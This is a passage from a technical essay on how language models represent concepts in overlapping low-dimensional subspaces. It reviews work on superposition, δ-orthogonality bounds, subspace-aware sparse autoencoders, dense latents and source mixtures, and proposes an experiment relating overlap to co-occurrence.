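Neither matrix came from fitting the analogies, so overfitting can't explain the improvement. Both matrices have full rank, so strictly speaking they don't select a subspace. But keeping only their 256 strongest directions, out of 4,096, left the accuracy intact. This suggests that the relevant meanings and word forms each combine additively within a much smaller part of the space. Feucht and colleagues don't report the angles between the two parts. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap score of about 0.06,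 which is the baseline for any claim that meaning and form are separate.

The check fails for some relations because it treats each one as a fixed vector to be added. If "opposite" were such a vector, adding it to "possible" would give "impossible", and adding it again would have to give "possible" back, which only a zero vector can do. A rotation by 180 degrees could represent opposites, so failing the check doesn't rule out an orderly code. Other errors are harder to interpret because the word nearest to the sum is often one of the three that went into it.

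*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) presents a related theory of prompts that teach a task by example. In this theory, a transformer extracts a vector for a task such as "give the capital", and adding it to any suitable word vector yields the answer. The paper cites experiments in which adding such a vector to "Poland" or "China" produced the right city. The theory assumes that a word's vector is the sum of a task part, a part for the specific answer and noise. It therefore explains how a model could use an additive code but doesn't show that real models have one.

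Beijing very probably appeared many times in Llama 2's training data, so finding it by arithmetic tests additivity rather than generalization. To test generalization, researchers could teach a language model invented words for colours and shapes, leave some colour-shape pairs out of its training, and then compare its answers on those pairs with the activations that the parallelogram check predicts.

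## Dense subspaces that overlap with one another

A network can also combine the factored and superposed codes. In a *mixed code*, each concept densely uses its own small subspace. There are too many subspaces for all of them to be mutually orthogonal, but only a few are in use on any one input. For example, weekdays might fill one plane and months another, with the two planes a degree or two short of perpendicular. Large language models handle far more concepts than they have dimensions, so a mixed code is probably a better guess about them than either pure code. It is also harder to detect, because it can pass most of the tests for a factored code.

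### Definitions of the mixed code

Engels and colleagues proposed a *multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis* to go with their definition of irreducible features. It writes an activation as

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₙfₙ,

where *n* is much larger than the width. Each fᵢ is an irreducible feature with a few coordinates, all zero on most inputs, and the columns of Vᵢ span its subspace. Every pair of subspaces must be *δ-orthogonal*, which means that |x · y| ≤ δ for any unit vector x in one and any unit vector y in the other. In other words, the cosine of the first principal angle is at most δ. This is a stricter condition than a low overlap score. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal have a score of only 0.1, but they fail the condition for every δ below 1. Engels and colleagues describe their own evidence for the hypothesis as preliminary.

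Modell gives a looser definition. A network represents concepts in superposition if its activation is

x = φ₁(z₁) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η(ξ),

where zᵢ is the value of concept *i*, φᵢ maps the values to a curve or surface, and η(ξ) covers everything else in the input. This definition limits neither the angles between subspaces nor the number of concepts in use. Codes F and S both satisfy it, so evidence for superposition in this sense, such as the steering of release years, counts against a combination code but not against a factored one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, add that only a few concepts contribute to each input. They speak of superposition only when the dimensions of the subspaces add up to more than the width.

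### How many planes fit in 4,096 dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal planes, but it holds far more if the planes can overlap slightly. Suppose no direction in one plane may have a cosine above 0.1 with any direction in another. Two random planes break this limit with a probability of about one in 100 million. A set of 100 million random planes contains 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, of which about 50 million break the limit. Removing one plane from each of those pairs leaves about 50 million planes that all meet the limit.

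Engels and colleagues prove a general version. The number of *k*-dimensional subspaces that fit in an *m*-dimensional space is at least (1/k) exp(C₁δ²m/k²) and at most exp(C₂(m − k)δ² log(1/δ)), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Both bounds grow exponentially with *m*, but they are very far apart. If the lower bound is close to the truth, they point out, there is a strong incentive to fit each concept into as few dimensions as possible. Random subspaces overlap more when they have more dimensions, which also suggests that fewer of them fit. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest cosine between two random planes averages about 0.03, compared with about 0.09 for two random ten-dimensional subspaces.

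These counts don't measure how many planes a network can use at once. Each other plane in use, if it holds a vector of length 1, typically changes the reading along a given direction by 1/64, or about 0.016. Twenty of them change it by about 0.07. On a ring of radius 1, that is an error of 4 degrees, which hardly matters for weekdays, since neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart. On a ring of 365 dates, it is an error of four days. A threshold can remove the faint trace that other concepts leave in an unused plane, but it can't correct a graded value that is present. Fewer concepts can therefore be active alongside a finely graded concept than alongside a yes-or-no feature before the errors matter.

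Guarantees that cover every possible input are much more restrictive. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) cites a condition under which a decoder that knows the subspaces can always identify the active ones. The number of active subspaces must be below ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest cosine between subspaces, so a μ of 0.1 allows only five.

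Typical inputs allow more. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, studies single directions and shows that reading *k* active features out of *n* takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log n for typical inputs, compared with k² log n for a guarantee covering all inputs. For random directions and no noise, every reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − p if

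m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/p).

With a million features, an error of at most ½ and a 99 per cent chance of success, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features.

### What the four tests return

Suppose a network stores 10,000 concepts on random planes in 4,096 dimensions, and a researcher studies five that are always in use together. Each concept varies in two dimensions and the pooled data vary in ten, as with the factored code in the five-factor experiment. The separate counts must add up to more than the pooled count only when the researcher includes more than 2,048 concepts.

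The code for these five concepts also looks factored on the other tests. Rotating one plane barely changes the coordinates in the other four. If the factors vary independently, the mutual information between the coordinates in two planes is only about 0.003 bits, far less than the error of the usual estimators. Because the code is additive, every parallelogram closes, and a readout trained on some combinations works on the rest.

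Clear failures require planes that overlap much more than random ones do. On the standard account of superposition, training might produce such planes because overlap between two concepts does no harm if they never occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that a purely geometric score weights an overlap the same whether two concepts are often active together or never are, although the actual interference depends on how often they co-occur and how strongly each is active.

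| Test | Five concepts always in use together | Two concepts that rarely meet, on heavily overlapping planes |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 2 each, 10 pooled | 2 each, 4 pooled unless the angle is below about 37 degrees |
| Rotation | changes only the intended concept | changes both concepts when both are present |
| Independence | coordinates almost independent | mostly reflects how often the two occur together |
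| New combinations | parallelograms close and readouts transfer | parallelograms close but readouts may fail |

Ordinary text rarely triggers the failures in the last column, because it rarely contains the two concepts together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", an unusual combination that a network might have to represent without help from familiar associations. A held-out test that samples combinations at random from a balanced grid would also miss this problem if all of the grid's concepts appeared together in training.

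### Correlated features and rings without a reserved plane

Concepts that often occur together might be expected to avoid overlapping. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that the opposite can happen. They trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words present in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each list covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared. If wᵢ is the direction for word *i*, fᵢ is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is a constant, the network reconstructs the word as

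f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ), summing over every other word *j*.

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a feature's reading because their directions overlap with its own. If "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". The two words often occur together, so this interference helps more often than it hurts. Prieto and colleagues call it *constructive interference*.

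In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order. The training task didn't refer to the calendar, but January appears in more passages with February and December than with August. In the same plane, "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they usually appear with. So features in superposition can form an ordered ring without a subspace reserved for them. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal.

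Words related to the Beatles depended on interference even more. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 on ordinary text but close to zero when each word appeared alone. In 81 per cent of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction.

These layouts depended on a shortage of dimensions. With twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, the network formed a ring when it had fewer than 6 dimensions and opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own orthogonal direction. In the networks trained on text, the months lost their ring and became orthogonal as the width grew, but the Roman numerals were still in order at a width where the months were orthogonal. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favoured shared layouts because they can reconstruct correlated words with smaller weights.

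Prieto and colleagues distinguish these rings from ones that arise because a task requires a quantity. They trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities at most once. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe recovered them for held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced accuracy from 97.9 to 93.2 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 22.4 per cent. Correlations between cities can't explain the learned map, so there is no reason to expect it to fade in a wider network.

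The month and weekday rings in language models could be of either kind. Interventions show that the models use the rings, but not why the rings are there. Training the same model at several widths would help to tell which kind they are, since a ring that saves space should fade as the width grows. It is uncertain how far the autoencoder results carry over to language models, because an autoencoder that only records which words are present is much simpler.

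### Autoencoders that look for subspaces

An ordinary sparse autoencoder uses single directions, which are a poor match for a concept that fills a plane. If the values lie on a circle and only one direction may be active at a time, reconstructing every point to within a tenth of the radius takes 16 lines through the centre. If two directions may be active together, two are enough. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a subspace of *q* dimensions with at most *k* directions active, where *k* < *q*, the number of directions needed grows at least as fast as (r/ε)^((q−k)/k). Here *r* is the length of the activations and ε is the permitted error.

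Bhalla and colleagues looked for this fragmentation in Llama 3.1 8B, testing five sparse autoencoder designs on concepts such as age, colour and temperature. All five spread each concept over many partly redundant directions, well over the number of dimensions the concept occupied. An autoencoder could in principle instead give each concept a compact group of directions that spans its subspace.

The fragments of one concept also don't always point in similar directions. In a test on colours, days and temperature, grouping directions by how often they were active together recovered the three concepts, but grouping them by angle did not. The test covered only three directions per concept, but its result may partly explain why Engels and colleagues, who grouped directions by angle, found so few irreducible features.

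Dalili and Mahdavi built an autoencoder, SASA, whose basic unit is a small subspace. The version for GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six directions and keeps the 20 groups that respond most strongly to each activation. A penalty reduces the number of dimensions a group uses when fewer than six are enough. They compared SASA with three ordinary designs that had equally large dictionaries and the same training data.

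| Measure on GPT-2 small | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Share of a family's signal carried by units other than its main ones | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Model performance preserved when reconstructions replace activations | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of predictions from written explanations of the units | 83.2% | 88.4% |

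The first two rows support the idea that many concepts need several dimensions, but they don't test whether one concept's dimensions are orthogonal to another's. GPT-2 small has a width of 768 and can fit at most 128 orthogonal six-dimensional subspaces, so an autoencoder with 4,096 groups assumes a mixed code. It is also unclear what counts as one concept, because a single group responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region.

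The interventions are more informative about overlap. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, removing the part of an activation that lay in the main month group lowered the probability of month names from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent in prompts that called for a month. Removing the part in the weekday group lowered it only to 84.7 per cent. The two subspaces therefore have largely separate effects, even though months and weekdays are closely related. But each prompt called for only one of the two concepts, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model has to use both at once.

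### Directions in use most of the time

Sparse autoencoders also learn some "dense" units, which are active on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined units active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

To test whether the dense units were a by-product of training the autoencoder, researchers removed the subspace those units span from the model's activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense units. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser units had no such effect, so the dense activity comes from the language model itself. Many of the dense units formed pairs with almost opposite directions. An autoencoder's units can't have negative strengths, so it needs two units to represent both directions along a line.

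Some of these lines track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others track the part of speech or how uncertain the model is about the next token. These quantities are relevant to nearly every prediction. If language models behave like the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, they should reserve some dimensions for them and make rarer concepts share the rest. The removal experiment shows that the dense subspace exists, but not that rarer features stay out of it.

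Another kind of dense unit seems to share a direction between concepts by separating different concepts in different passages. In one passage, a pair of opposite units separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model to judge which unit's typical text the output resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same passage, and 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other passages. Within one document, such a direction could look dedicated to one concept, and only comparing documents would show that it is shared.

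### Mixtures of sources

The mixed code requires most subspaces to be out of use at any one time. Ray, Riechers and Shai of Simplex offer a reason why they would be, in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026). Training text comes from many different sources, such as forum posts and instruction manuals, and each document usually has just one. A predictor must therefore estimate which source it is reading as well as the current state of that source. For two sources A and B, the full belief is

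η = (w_A η_A, w_B η_B), with w_A + w_B = 1.

Here η_A is the belief about the state of source A, assuming that A is the source, and w_A is the probability that it is. As evidence for A falls, w_A shrinks, and so does the set of points that represents A's states. Suppose the odds start equal and each token makes B 1.1 times as likely relative to A. After 50 tokens the odds are 117 to 1 in favour of B, and A's part of the code has shrunk to less than 1 per cent of its full size. Ray and colleagues call the result "sparse dense subspaces", because few sources remain likely but each uses several dimensions.

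Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a mixture of two Mess3 processes with different settings. Both processes emit the same three symbols, so no single token reveals the source. A linear map recovered the weighted beliefs from the activations with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. These beliefs vary in five dimensions, although next-token probabilities vary in only two. Ray and colleagues note that instead of shrinking each source's beliefs by its weight, a network could store them at full size and keep the weights separately.

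The experiment doesn't test overlap, because five dimensions fit easily into the network. The linear map would also work whether or not the two sources had orthogonal subspaces. With 2,000 sources of three states each, the beliefs would need 5,999 dimensions, and a network of width 4,096 would have to compress them.

If it did so with random overlapping subspaces, interference should be worst at the start of a document. The combined interference in any direction would be about half as strong as the signal from a single source when 1,000 sources are equally likely, and about 2 per cent as strong when only two are left.

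### Measuring overlap against co-occurrence

Detecting a mixed code calls for an experiment that varies how often concepts meet. Mixtures of artificial sources would make this possible:

1. Create 200 factors that need two dimensions each, and many sources that each use five of them. Vary how often two factors share a source, from never to always, while keeping every factor equally common.
2. Train transformers of width 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 on the mixture. The factors need 400 dimensions in total, so they can all be orthogonal in the two wider networks but not in the two narrower ones.
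3. Find each factor's plane from vary-one data. Measure the overlap score for every pair and divide it by the chance level.
4. Measure *leakage* on sequences that contain both factors, including pairs that never met in training. Rotate one factor's part of the activation and record how much the predictions for the other change.

A factored code would give no overlap and no leakage, however often a pair occurs together, but it is possible only in the two wider networks. A mixed code with randomly placed planes would give an overlap score near chance for every pair. If training places planes according to use, the standard account predicts more overlap and leakage for pairs that rarely occur together, while constructive interference would produce more overlap for pairs that occur together more often than chance. Both effects could operate at once, and overlap would then be highest for the pairs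 that occur together least often and most often.

Overlap has several causes, and comparing widths helps distinguish superposition from shared meaning. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that when many features share a space of *m* dimensions, their typical overlap is proportional to √(1/m). The overlap score is squared, so doubling the width should halve the score if superposition is the cause. There is no reason to expect overlap from shared meaning to shrink in this way. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) finds more overlap between the subspaces for sentiment and depression, which both involve positive or negative feeling, than between either of them and the subspace for political leaning.

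A low overlap score in a narrow network could also mean that the network has dropped some factors. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows that in the standard toy model, only some features get directions of appreciable length until the network reaches a critical width, above which they all do. Before comparing the factors' planes, the experiment therefore has to confirm that the network predicts each factor well.

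For pretrained language models, the evidence from width is still indirect. In the toy model, loss falls in inverse proportion to width once every feature has a direction. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports that in open-weight language models, loss falls roughly as the width to the power −0.91, close to the toy model's −1. But loss depends on much more than interference, and we can't tell from the exponent which concepts overlap.
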